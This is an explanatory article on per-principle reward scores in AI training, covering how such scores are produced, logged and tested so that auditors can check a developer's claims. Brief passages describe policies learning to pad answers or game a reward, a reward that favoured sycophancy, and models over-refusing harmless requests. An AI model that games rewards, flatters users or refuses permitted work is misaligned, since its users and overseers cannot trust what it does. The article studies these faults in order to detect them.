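# Per-principle reward scores as a means of auditing AI training and holding developers to account

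## What per-principle scores are and what an auditor would ask of them

Per-principle reward scores are separate numbers that some AI training systems give a response, one for each named principle, such as honesty or harmlessness. The system combines these scores into a single reward, and training pushes the model toward responses with higher rewards. Several research groups argue that publishing the separate scores would let outsiders audit training. They could see which principle led to a reward, dispute the importance the developer gave it, and compare the model's behavior with a published set of principles. These checks depend on each score measuring the principle it is named after.

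### How a judgment becomes a number

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece according to learned probabilities. Predicting text well does not make the program a good assistant, so developers train it further on judgments of its answers. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because people cannot read every response that training generates, developers first build a second model, called the reward model, to judge responses in their place. It takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy.

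In the usual recipe, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, the reward model learns from comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. The developer then adjusts the reward model until its scores predict those choices under a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

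P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If the scores are equal, an annotator has an even chance of picking A, and if A leads by 2 points, the chance is about 88%. The formula doesn't include the annotator's reasons, and the data usually doesn't either.

Next the policy writes responses to many prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds the average score rises, and any trait that happens to raise the score becomes more common. Wang and colleagues give the example of a reward model that scores long answers higher regardless of quality, which teaches the policy to pad its answers.

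### What a single number leaves out

Suppose a system scores two responses on three principles, with weights of 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.3 for honesty and 0.2 for harmlessness. Response A is thorough but overstates its evidence, while response B is less detailed but states what is unknown.

| | Helpfulness (0.5) | Honesty (0.3) | Harmlessness (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.71 |
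| Response B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| A's lead after weighting | +0.15 | −0.12 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

The aggregation is the rule that turns several scores into one reward. Here it is a weighted sum, a form still in use. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) also computes its reward as a sum of graded items whose weights add up to 1.

The totals show only that A narrowly beat B. The bottom row shows that A's advantage in helpfulness was just large enough to outweigh its deficits in honesty and harmlessness, so training on this pair favors the less honest response. The narrow margin does not necessarily weaken this effect. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, trained their policies by keeping the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt and discarding the rest. That procedure would train the policy on A and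 discard B.

Different mixtures of scores can also produce the same total, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. A response that scored 0.71 on all three principles would tie with A, although A is much less honest. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, calls a reward "a compressed decision that hides how it was earned". A conventional reward model outputs only the total, so there are no per-principle scores to recover.

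### Why a written constitution left the same gap

Developers can make training more open by writing down the principles they use. In *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) noted that people can learn little about a model's objectives from tens of thousands of human preference labels, even published ones, because nobody can take in their combined effect. They replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a short list of principles, which they called a constitution. The word now covers any developer's written statement of the principles its model should follow. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) describes this readable document as a main difference from earlier methods and as crucial to public trust and accountability.

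Bai and colleagues published the 16 harmlessness principles they wrote, but their method made it hard to trace how the principles affected a particular score. For each pair of responses, the system drew one principle at random and asked a language model which response was better by that principle. Under one principle, the model had to pick the less harmful response, choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. Each answer became a training label. The researchers produced 182,831 of these labels, or roughly 11,400 per principle if the draws were even. They combined them with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness and trained one reward model on all of them.

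That reward model gives one score. A log of the random draws, if someone had kept one, would show which principle was behind each training label, but not which was behind the score of a new response, because that score reflects all the labels at once. The mixture of data set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and the method included no written weight that anyone could dispute.

Bai and colleagues drew principles at random because varying the principle made the reward model more robust than using one principle throughout. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) kept the procedure in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They suggested that averaging the verdicts under all the principles for every comparison might give better data, but did not test the idea because of the computing it would require. Averaging would still have produced a single label, but the system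 would first have had to compute a verdict for each principle, and those verdicts are the kind of record an auditor needs.

Constitutions have since grown longer and more detailed. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's current constitution for its Claude models, says it plays a crucial role in training and warns that Claude's behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reported that its uses include generating training data and ranking responses. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar welcomed the document's openness about values but objected that it gives little context on how Anthropic uses it in training.

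### Auditability, accountability and interpretability

A reward is auditable if someone can reconstruct and test how it came about. In the example, an outsider must be able to obtain the six scores and three weights, recompute 0.71 and 0.70, and rerun the scoring to see whether it gives the same numbers. The auditor does not need to understand how the scoring model works internally. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity for systematic, independent evaluation against predefined standards, whether or not the system is inherently transparent or explainable. Auditability depends largely on documentation, traceable data and access to logs.

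Interpretability concerns whether people can understand how a model arrives at its output. A laboratory might understand its reward model very well but keep no logs, so nobody could check last month's training run. A judge, which is a language model prompted to grade responses against a criterion, may be hard to interpret, but anyone with access can still inspect its instructions, version and grades if these are recorded.

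Whether an auditor can check a claim depends on how specific the claim is, as well as on the system. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) argues that a claim about an AI agent is auditable only when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. Applied to rewards, the same test rules out "We train for honesty", but "honesty had a weight of 0.3 in every reward computed in the March run" can pass if the developer kept the weights and the scores. If part of the record is missing, the right verdict may be that the claim is undecidable.

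The political scientist Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Openness alone is not enough, because publishing information does not oblige anyone to answer for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies this definition to machine learning and reports that the definition's supporters consider transparency and explainability necessary but not sufficient for accountability. A developer could therefore publish the whole table for A and B and remain unaccountable. It becomes accountable when a named party has to defend the 0.3 on honesty to someone who can reject the defense and impose consequences.

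### What the auditor wants to know

An auditor with access to per-principle scores would first ask which principle drove a training signal. For A and B, the arithmetic shows that it was helpfulness. The auditor can then check how often a less honest response wins narrowly for the same reason. One such win proves little, but thousands would suggest that the system is teaching the policy to trade honesty for helpfulness.

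An auditor would also ask about the weights and whether anyone can contest them. If honesty and helpfulness each had a weight of 0.4, A would score 0.66 and B 0.72, and training would favor B. Arithmetic can't show which set of weights is correct. Someone chose the weights, and a critic needs to know what they are and what would change under different ones.

Finally, an auditor would ask whether the model's behavior matches the constitution. A developer may publish a principle, score it faithfully and give it a large weight, yet the trained model may still not follow it. The auditor therefore needs evidence about the model's behavior as well as its rewards.

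Answering all three questions requires each score to respond only to what its label names, a condition that can be called label faithfulness. Suppose the helpfulness score in the example partly measures length, and A is simply longer. The sums in the table would still be right, but helpfulness did not drive the signal in the way the auditor supposed. Lowering the weight on "helpfulness" would partly penalize long answers, and a rise in the score during training would not show that the model had become more helpful.

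### The case for separate scores, and the sceptic's reply

Wang and colleagues argue for separate scores with a hypothetical reward model whose high score for a response is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. A developer who saw this breakdown could spot the bias toward verbosity and reset the model to score on helpfulness alone. Their system, ArmoRM, predicts scores for 19 such objectives and uses a small network to weight them according to the prompt.

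Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, go further and present decomposed rewards as a path to "accountable, auditable alignment". They criticize Constitutional AI for folding all its rules into one judgment, and their system instead keeps separate scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They argue that if a model began refusing too many requests, a developer could trace the change to an overweighted safety term and correct it without disturbing the rest. This is plausible, but their experiments measured resistance to attacks, unnecessary refusals and general ability, not whether anyone could diagnose a fault from the scores.

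Gaebler and colleagues offer firmer evidence. They turned Claude's constitution into 329 separately scored items and used 89 of them in their experiments. To set the starting weights, they had three language models rank responses using the constitution as a guide, then fitted weights that reproduced each model's rankings. For one of them, Google's Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was positive, so the reward favored flattery even though the constitution discourages it. Because sycophancy had its own item, the researchers could see the fault and replace the positive weight with a penalty. To test this change, they asked models to rate the same piece of writing after a user had praised it and after a user had disparaged it. The penalty substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings, including on kinds of text absent from training.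 They attribute the remaining gap partly to grading errors.

A sceptic could still question whether the labels describe what the scores measure. Long before reward models existed, McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, mocked programmers who name a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and then assume that it understands. In the passage, which *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, McDermott suggested calling the code "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood. If the three columns in the table above were renamed G1, G2 and G3, A would still beat B by 0.01, so nothing in the arithmetic justifies calling the middle column honesty.

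Nobody can yet find the reason for a score simply by looking inside the reward model. *reward-lens* (2026), which introduces a software library for studying reward models' internals, calls these models the least mechanistically understood part of the process that aligns language models. Its main experiment compared two ways of finding out which internal components matter to a score. One splits the score into contributions from each component that add up to the total, and the other intervenes on a component and measures the effect. In two production reward models, the contributions did not predict the effects of the interventions. This shows that a tidy breakdown of a score can misidentify its causes, but it does not show that an honesty score is wrong, because the experiment tested the models' internal components rather than their named outputs.

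Labels also cover only what someone thought to name. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes ArmoRM's interpretability as limited to the predefined objectives. Dineen and colleagues concede that a failure outside their list of questions may go unpunished, and Gaebler and colleagues add that optimization may shift toward behavior the list omits.

Proponents answer the charge of wishful naming by arguing that testing can justify a label. An auditor could rewrite response A so that only its honesty changes, score it again, and check that the honesty score changes while the other two do not. The proponents' own findings show why such tests are needed. Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's objectives were highly correlated with verbosity, and had to add a correction.

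## Choosing how to produce the scores and what to record

A developer who wants separate scores must first choose how to produce them, and that choice determines much of what an auditor can later inspect. A reward model can learn to predict each score from ratings, or a language model can grade responses against written criteria. Some researchers instead look for components in preference data and name them afterwards. Depending on the method, the records may preserve the exact standard a response had to meet or only a label.

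### Heads trained on ratings

ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues built on Meta's Llama-3 8B, learns its 19 scores directly from ratings rather than from choices between two responses. Some preference datasets, such as UltraFeedback, began as ratings. Each response in UltraFeedback has ratings from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, plus an overall score. Converting these ratings into preferences loses information, because a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

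The researchers started from a Llama-3 model that already worked as an ordinary single-score reward model, and froze it so that its parameters no longer changed. When this model reads a prompt x and a response y, its last layer produces a long list of numbers, f(x, y), that represents the text. The researchers attached 19 heads, outputs that each predict one rating. A head multiplies every number in the list by its own coefficient and adds up the results:

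r_i(x, y) = w_i · f(x, y)

Linear regression on eight datasets chose the coefficients w_i that brought the predictions closest to the recorded ratings.

The system then has to combine the 19 scores. Wang and colleagues considered fixed weights too rigid, since safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and very little when it asks for help with a math problem. Their gating network therefore sets new weights for each prompt. The weights g_i(x) are never negative and always add up to 1. The reward is

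R(x, y) = Σ g_i(x) · r′_i(x, y)

where r′_i is a head's score after a correction for length. To train the gating network, the researchers kept everything else fixed and adjusted the weights until the rewards predicted the preferred responses in ten preference datasets, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

Because the model is public, anyone can read the 19 scores and 19 weights for a response and recompute its reward. The weights depend only on the prompt, so they are the same for every response to that prompt.

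The record is less complete in other ways. Nobody chose how much honesty should count for a given prompt. The gating network uses the weight that best reproduced the preference data, so the record contains a number but no reason for it that a critic could dispute. The heads also give scores without explanations and have no written criteria. A head called "honesty" predicts the ratings in a dataset column of that name, so an auditor has to find the dataset's rating instructions to learn what the head should measure.

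### A judge that reads written criteria

A judge grades responses against a criterion, a testable statement derived from a principle. The developer can reword a criterion without collecting new ratings. An auditor can read the same criterion, ask the judge to grade the responses again, or try a different judge.

In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for this task at NVIDIA. Their criteria, which they call principles, take yes-or-no answers. People often disagree about what separates a rating of 3 from a 4, and the researchers expected less disagreement over yes-or-no questions such as whether a response is concise.

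The researchers took the criteria from people's written comments instead of a constitution. The dataset had 40,821 prompts, each with two responses and up to three comments per response. A language model read each comment, listed the qualities mentioned, and marked each one as met, unmet or partly met. The model also had to quote the words that supported each verdict, because early trials without quotations often produced invented criteria. From a comment on one piece of corrected code, for example, it extracted "includes inline comments" and marked it as unmet.

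The researchers dropped the partly met items and kept a quality only if every annotator of that response had mentioned something similar. This cut about 1.2 million items to around 100,000, and merging items with the same meaning left 33,000. Three volunteers checked 126 of them, and the majority agreed with the extracted verdict in 88.9% of cases, although the volunteers agreed only moderately with one another.

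The trained model estimates how likely "Yes" and "No" are as answers, and the score is the difference between their logarithms:

score = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 90% and "No" 10%, the score is about 2.2. If the two are equally likely, the score is zero. The score therefore shows which answer the model favors and how strongly. One version answers immediately, in less than a tenth of a second. Another first writes out its reasoning, which an auditor can read, and takes more than ten seconds.

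When the researchers used the slower version to train a policy, they attached one criterion to each prompt and did not show it to the policy. The score on that criterion was the whole reward, so an auditor could see which criterion produced any given reward. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, the reward model never received the principle, so nobody could rescore a response under a different one.

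This setup has no written weights, so how much clarity matters compared with accuracy depends on how often each appears in the training data. An auditor would have to count the criteria to work out their relative weight, and a critic would have to argue about the mix of data.

### A fixed program of questions

QA-LIGN asks the same 167 questions about every response. Dineen and colleagues gave a constitution to two commercial language models, which wrote the questions and sorted them into 40 dimensions under harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness. The transparency dimension, under honesty, starts with a yes-or-no question about whether the response discloses uncertainties, limitations or assumptions. It then has graded questions, including how clearly the response indicates where its information came from. The judge answers each question with a grade and a one-sentence reason, or marks it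 as not applicable.

A fixed procedure turns the answers into a reward:

1. If the response fails any yes-or-no question in a dimension, that dimension scores −1.
2. Otherwise the letter grades become numbers (A is 1, B is 0.5, C is 0.1, D is −0.5 and F is −1), and the lowest one becomes the dimension's score.
3. Each principle's score is the average of its dimensions.
4. The reward is either the harmlessness score or the average of all three principles, whichever is lower.

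Suppose a response scores 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.6 for honesty and 0.2 for harmlessness. The average is 0.5, but harmlessness is lower, so the reward is 0.2. Making the response slightly more honest would not raise the reward, which depends only on harmlessness here. If harmlessness were above the average, the three principles would count equally. A table of weights would not show this switch, but anyone who has the rule can work it out.

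The rest of the rule can reward the policy for writing a worse draft. The policy writes a draft, a short critique and a revision, and the system scores the draft (R1) and the revision (R2) separately, then adds the two scores. If the revision is better, the system also adds ten times the improvement, and if it is worse, the system subtracts the difference. The total is 11·R2 − 9·R1 when the revision is better and 2·R2 otherwise. For a given revision, a better draft never raises the total and can lower it. For example, a revision scored 0.5 gives a total of 3.7 if the draft scored 0.2, but only 1.0 if the draft also scored 0.5.

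Dineen and colleagues found that harmful content persisted in the drafts after 100 training steps. They expected longer training to fix this, reasoning that the reward encourages good drafts as well as good revisions. The reward formula gives reason to doubt that, although drafts could still improve if better drafts led to better revisions. An outsider can spot the problem from the published formula, without access to the model or its scores.

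The individual answers give an auditor the most detailed record of any system discussed here. They also show where the principles overlap. Helpfulness has a dimension called "Accuracy", honesty has "Truthfulness", and harmlessness has "Avoidance of Misinformation", so one false statement could lower all three scores. An auditor would have to look at the answers behind the scores to see that the drops share a cause.

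Dineen and colleagues also argue that 167 independent checks protect against reward hacking, in which a policy learns to earn high scores without improving, because the policy would have to game every check at once. But the same judge answers all 167 questions. If that judge is biased toward a certain style, responses in that style could get more favorable answers to many questions at once.

### Components found in data and named afterwards

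Ratings for many separate qualities are expensive to collect, so several research groups train on ordinary preferences instead, let the method find components, and work out later what the components mean.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with a system called SARM. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a few active features from a much larger set, in the hope that each feature will represent one idea. SARM uses one trained on the middle layer of Llama-3. For the 8B model, it has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The reward is a weighted sum of the feature activations, with weights learned from ordinary preference data.

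To name the features, the researchers collected passages that activated each one and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify what the passages had in common. Feature 60427 has a positive weight and is titled "Ethical considerations". Two of its three sample passages concern privacy and respect, but the third is a closing line, "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." GPT-4o's output still listed no clear deviations from the theme. An auditor who relied on the title would think the reward favored ethical content, when part of the effect might come from polite endings.

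The weights can be useful even when the feature names are doubtful. Zhang and colleagues used labeled safety data to find the feature most closely tied to preferred responses on safety prompts, then multiplied its weight. Rewards for such responses rose, while rewards for everything else barely changed. This method of choosing the feature did not depend on GPT-4o's description of it, so neither did the result.

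Decomposed reward models use principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the perpendicular directions along which data varies most, and each direction becomes a head. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that the first head follows majority preference while others specialize in different attributes. It calls the result highly interpretable, but that description can't cover most of the heads. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they did not examine each of their models' 2,048 or 4,096 heads by hand, and they leave open whether the last hundred capture anything but noise.

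Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, trained a gating network and a set of heads, called experts, together on preference pairs. They added terms to the training objective that encourage the gating network to use few experts for each prompt and the experts to differ from one another. A language model then named each expert based on the prompts for which it was used most, for example "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". An auditor can learn from such a name what kind of request an expert handles, but not which principle it applies to the response.

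All these systems let an auditor break a reward down completely into its components. But none starts from a written principle, so an auditor checking a constitution would have to match its clauses to components the developer never designed to represent them.

### What separate scores cost in accuracy

Developers might resist separate scores if using them made reward models worse. The usual test measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The table compares results on this test for systems that produce separate scores and models that produce a single score.

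| System | Test | Split scores | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (2024) | RewardBench | 89.0 | 83.6 |
| RLBFF, fast version (2025) | RM-Bench | 83.6 | 78.5 |
| RLBFF, fast version (2025) | JudgeBench | 76.3 | 68.9 |
| SARM (2025) | RewardBench 2 | 73.6 | 71.8 |
| SARM, retested (2026) | General preference data | 75.7 | 83.5 |
| Sparse experts (2026) | General preference data | 83.8 | 83.5 |
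| Sparse experts (2026) | Reddit answers | 70.2 | 70.7 |

ArmoRM's result mattered in 2024 because it came close to the 89.3 of a reward model with 340 billion parameters, more than forty times its size. ArmoRM was built on the single-score model in the table. Compared with that model, it gained most on reasoning and difficult chat comparisons, and was slightly worse on ordinary chat. Its heads and gating network also learned from additional datasets, which may explain some of the gain.

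Wang, Xiong and colleagues tested only the combined score and did not report how well individual heads worked. ArmoRM could still have scored 89.0 with a poor honesty head if the gating network gave that head little weight or other heads compensated. The score therefore supports using ArmoRM to rank responses, but gives little evidence about whether an auditor can trust any one of its 19 labels. The ranking result is also out of date. On RewardBench 2, an updated version of the test, Zhang and colleagues list ArmoRM at 66.5, below several single-score models of the same size.

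The RLBFF comparison controls for data better, since both models learned from the same prompts and responses. But the testers gave the RLBFF model a criterion suited to each benchmark category, which the single-score model did not get. When they used "accuracy of information" as the criterion for every category, the RLBFF model's lead shrank from 5.1 points to 3.4 on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 on JudgeBench. Some of the gain therefore came from the category-specific criteria.

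Wang, Zeng and colleagues also built PrincipleBench, which tests whether reward models follow a stated criterion. It contains 487 pairs of responses in which all three human annotators agreed that one response met the criterion and the other did not. The fast RLBFF model picked the right response 91.6% of the time. The single-score model scored 89.5% without seeing the criterion, so most of the pairs can be answered without it. The RLBFF model that writes out its reasoning led on the other two benchmarks but scored only 83.8% here. The researchers suspect that reasoning models focus on correctness and give too little weight to qualities such as clarity. An auditor who wants written explanations would therefore have to use the RLBFF model that followed the stated criterion less well on this test.

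The evidence on SARM is conflicting. Zhang and colleagues found that it beat every model they compared it with, including larger ones. When Wang, Mu and colleagues retested it on other preference data, it scored almost 8 points lower than a single-score model. Its feature descriptions matched the features' activity only slightly better than chance. Wang, Mu and colleagues' own sparse experts scored about the same as the single-score model, but 1 to 3 points lower than ordinary expert models, whose experts overlap heavily.

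The same researchers tried to adapt several reward models to new preferences, such as a taste for humor, by changing only the weights on their components. With 50 examples, the sparse experts' accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%. ArmoRM's accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, and it did not change on five of the seven preferences. ArmoRM may have had no heads for qualities like humor. Even so, the result shows that named heads and visible weights do not guarantee that changing the weights will have much effect.

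QA-LIGN's main experiment measured the trained policy instead of the reward model. Dineen and colleagues began with a version of Llama-3.1 8B that answered most harmful requests. They used 500 examples to teach it to write a draft, a critique and a revision. Then they trained it for 100 steps on harmful prompts, sampling five responses to each of 16 prompts per step. For comparison, they trained the same starting model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

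| | QA-LIGN, 100 steps | DPO, 100 steps | DPO, 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, six general safety tests | 18.7% | 34.9% | 18.4% |
| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 51.8% | 67.3% | 43.0% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.67% | 4.8% | 6.5% |

At 100 steps, QA-LIGN was clearly safer than DPO and refused fewer harmless requests. The longer DPO run matched QA-LIGN on the general tests and beat it on HarmBench, a standard collection of attacks, but refused more requests. That run had eight times as many steps but used smaller batches, so it processed only about twice as many examples. On AdvBench, QA-LIGN's preliminary training in drafting and revising reduced successful attacks from 91% to 81%, and the full training reduced them to 34%, so most of the improvement there came later. QA-LIGN also kept the starting model's general abilities and gained about 4% on grade-school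 math problems.

These results show that a policy can learn well from separately scored principles, but not that the separation caused the improvement, because the DPO models used a different training algorithm and did not revise their answers. In a closer comparison in the final published version, Dineen and colleagues report that QA-LIGN also outperformed the same reinforcement learning algorithm using leading reward models, given equivalent training.

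The method needed a lot of computation. Each training step needs 13,360 answers from the judge, because it must answer 167 questions about each of five responses to each of 16 prompts. That number doubles if the system grades every draft and revision. Training took 8 to 12 hours on eight high-end processors, and answering the questions took most of that time.

### What to record

Response A in the earlier example was thorough but overstated its evidence. The hypothetical log entry below records that response's honesty score, as graded by a judge, in a case where the developer sampled four responses to the prompt.

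| Field | Entry | Question an auditor cannot answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Does green tea prevent cancer?" | Was this principle relevant to the request? |
| Response | Full text, beginning "Yes, research has proved that green tea prevents cancer" | Does the response deserve its score? |
| Criterion text and version | "The response states how strong the evidence for its claims is." Version 3 | What did "honesty" mean in this run, and does that match the constitution? |
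| Raw score | 0.4 | How honest did the judge find the response, apart from its other qualities? |
| Judge's reason | "Presents mixed findings as proof." | Did the judge misread the response or the criterion? |
| Weight | 0.3 | How much did the developer make honesty count? |
| Aggregation rule | Add weight × score for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness | Would a different weight have changed the result? |
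| Final reward | 0.71 | Do the recorded scores account for the reward that training used? |
| Advantage | +1.04 | Did training make this response more likely or less likely? |

Matching entries for helpfulness and harmlessness would let an auditor add up the 0.71.

The last field, the advantage, depends on the other responses sampled for the same prompt, so a log should keep the rewards of the whole group. The advantage is how much better a response scored than the others, and it sets how strongly training reinforces that response. QA-LIGN calculates it by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of spread. If response A earned 0.71 and the other three earned 0.70, 0.62 and 0.57, the average is 0.65, the standard deviation is 0.0579, and response A's advantage is 0.06 / 0.0579, or about 1.04.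 Training would reinforce response A despite its low honesty score. In a group that averaged 0.80, the same reward of 0.71 would produce a negative advantage, and training would discourage the response.

The criterion needs a version number because developers revise its wording. If version 3 is more lenient than version 2, honesty scores could rise halfway through a run without any change in the policy. Developers also need to record the judge's model name, version, instructions and settings. Dineen and colleagues found it important to use a judge without safety training, because safety training caused false refusals. They also ran the judge at temperature zero, which makes a model choose its most probable output each time, so that repeated tests are more likely to give the same answers.

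The judge's reason for a score can reveal an obvious misreading, but it is generated text and may not describe what produced the score.

Some systems could not fill in every row. ArmoRM has no criterion text and no reasons, and its log would need a new set of weights for each prompt. For SARM, the criterion field could hold only a description that GPT-4o wrote after training. QA-LIGN has the text and the reasons, but its weights depend on which branch of the rule applies, so its log would have to record the branch. It would also have to record both the draft and the revision.

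Such a log need not take much space. QA-LIGN's 100 steps would produce about 2.7 million answers if the judge graded every draft and revision. At 500 bytes each, they would take up roughly 1.3 gigabytes.

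## Testing whether the scores are separate from one another

The three scores logged for each response may all reflect one general impression of quality. If so, response A's thoroughness would raise both its honesty and helpfulness scores, and an auditor would mistake an effect of helpfulness for an effect of honesty. Entanglement means that one principle's score depends on qualities that belong to another.

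An auditor can start by correlating the scores, which requires only the log. With access to the reward model's parameters, the auditor can also compare the directions that different heads use inside the model. The most direct check, which also requires human ratings, is to measure whether a score becomes less accurate when a response's other qualities differ from the one under test.

### What a correlation can show

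Correlation runs from −1 to 1. Two scores that always rise and fall together in proportion have a correlation of 1, and scores with no linear relationship have a correlation of 0. A correlation of 0.9 between honesty and helpfulness might suggest that both scores reflect the same judgment.

Scores for different principles can correlate because good answers are often good in several ways. A model that knows a subject well tends to give correct, useful and clear answers, while a weak model may fail on all three. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) assumes in its theory that attribute scores, taken together, rise with overall preference. An auditor therefore needs to know how strongly human ratings of the same qualities correlate.

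Two NVIDIA datasets offer such a baseline. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 people rate 37,120 responses on five qualities, each from 0 to 4. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used stronger models to write the responses and had at least three people rate each one.

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
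| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Squaring the correlation between two ratings gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. In HelpSteer, correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness, and adding the other three qualities raises this to only 73.0%. In HelpSteer2, correctness accounts for 89%.

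If a reward model's helpfulness and correctness heads correlate at 0.9, the model may have learned the human ratings well. A correlation of 0.9 between helpfulness and verbosity would be far outside the range seen in human ratings and would need an explanation.

The human baseline also depends on which responses are rated. Coherence predicted helpfulness less well in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer, probably because nearly all the newer responses were coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4. An auditor should therefore compare human and machine correlations on the same responses.

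Neither dataset has ratings for honesty or harmlessness. UltraFeedback (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which supplied five of ArmoRM's heads, includes honesty ratings, but they came from OpenAI's GPT-4, so correlations among its ratings can't serve as a human baseline. Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on 400 pairs of responses. GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators 59.7% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another, but the comparison covered overall quality, not honesty.

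UltraFeedback also shows that two principles can be hard to separate. It defines a truthful response as one grounded in the instructions and in real-world knowledge, and an honest response as one that expresses uncertainty when the model does not know. A hedged guess that turns out to be wrong is honest but not truthful. In *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024), researchers built a reward model that infers from a few example choices whether a user cares about helpfulness, honesty or truthfulness. The model separated honesty from truthfulness less clearly than it separated either from helpfulness. The researchers suspect this is because the two are so close in meaning that choices based on one resemble choices based on the other.

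*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) used a separate preference model for each principle and found relatively strong correlations between some principles, but only weak ones between sycophancy and the rest. An average over all pairs would hide these differences, so an auditor should ask for the full table of correlations.

High correlations also leave little evidence for telling two scores apart. The useful cases are pairs in which one response is more honest and the other more helpful. For normally distributed qualities with correlation ρ, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gives a formula that works out to the share of such pairs:

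share = 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

When honesty and helpfulness are uncorrelated, the more honest response is the less helpful one in half of all pairs. At a correlation of 0.9, this is true of only 14% of pairs. In the other 86%, an honesty score that actually measured helpfulness would still pick the more honest response. Having so few pairs that separate the two also makes fitted weights unstable, because a few unusual pairs can shift them.

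### ArmoRM's correction for length

Wang, Xiong and colleagues say that most of ArmoRM's heads correlate highly with its verbosity head, but they give no figures. This correlation is suspicious because verbosity and helpfulness correlated only weakly in the human ratings in the table. The comparison is inexact, since ArmoRM's heads also learned from GPT-4's ratings and from other kinds of responses.

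Without negative weights, the gating network could not subtract verbosity from the reward, and any mixture of heads that favor long answers would also favor long answers. The researchers therefore subtracted a share of the verbosity score from each head before weighting:

r′_i = r_i − λ_i · r_verbose

They chose each λ_i so that the corrected score had zero correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. They used Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the calculation is simpler:

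λ_i = correlation × (spread of head i / spread of verbosity)

Suppose an honesty head has a correlation of 0.6 with verbosity, and their standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.2. Then λ is 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.2, or 0.3. The correction can reverse the order of two responses:

| | Honesty score | Verbosity score | Penalty | Corrected honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long response | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
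| Short response | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The long response led by 0.08 before the correction and trails by 0.04 after it.

This removes the overall trend on one dataset, but a bias can survive within it. If the honesty head still gave long answers higher scores on coding questions and lower scores on factual questions, the two effects could cancel out and leave a correlation of zero. The trend could then return on a different mix of prompts. The verbosity score also predicts how people would rate a response's level of detail, rather than the number of words, so the effects of any differences in length it doesn't capture remain in the other scores.

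The correction also does little about entanglement that has nothing to do with length. Suppose the honesty and helpfulness heads correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.6 with verbosity. Under ordinary correlation, removing verbosity from both leaves

(0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.69

Neither corrected score would track verbosity, yet the two would still overlap heavily.

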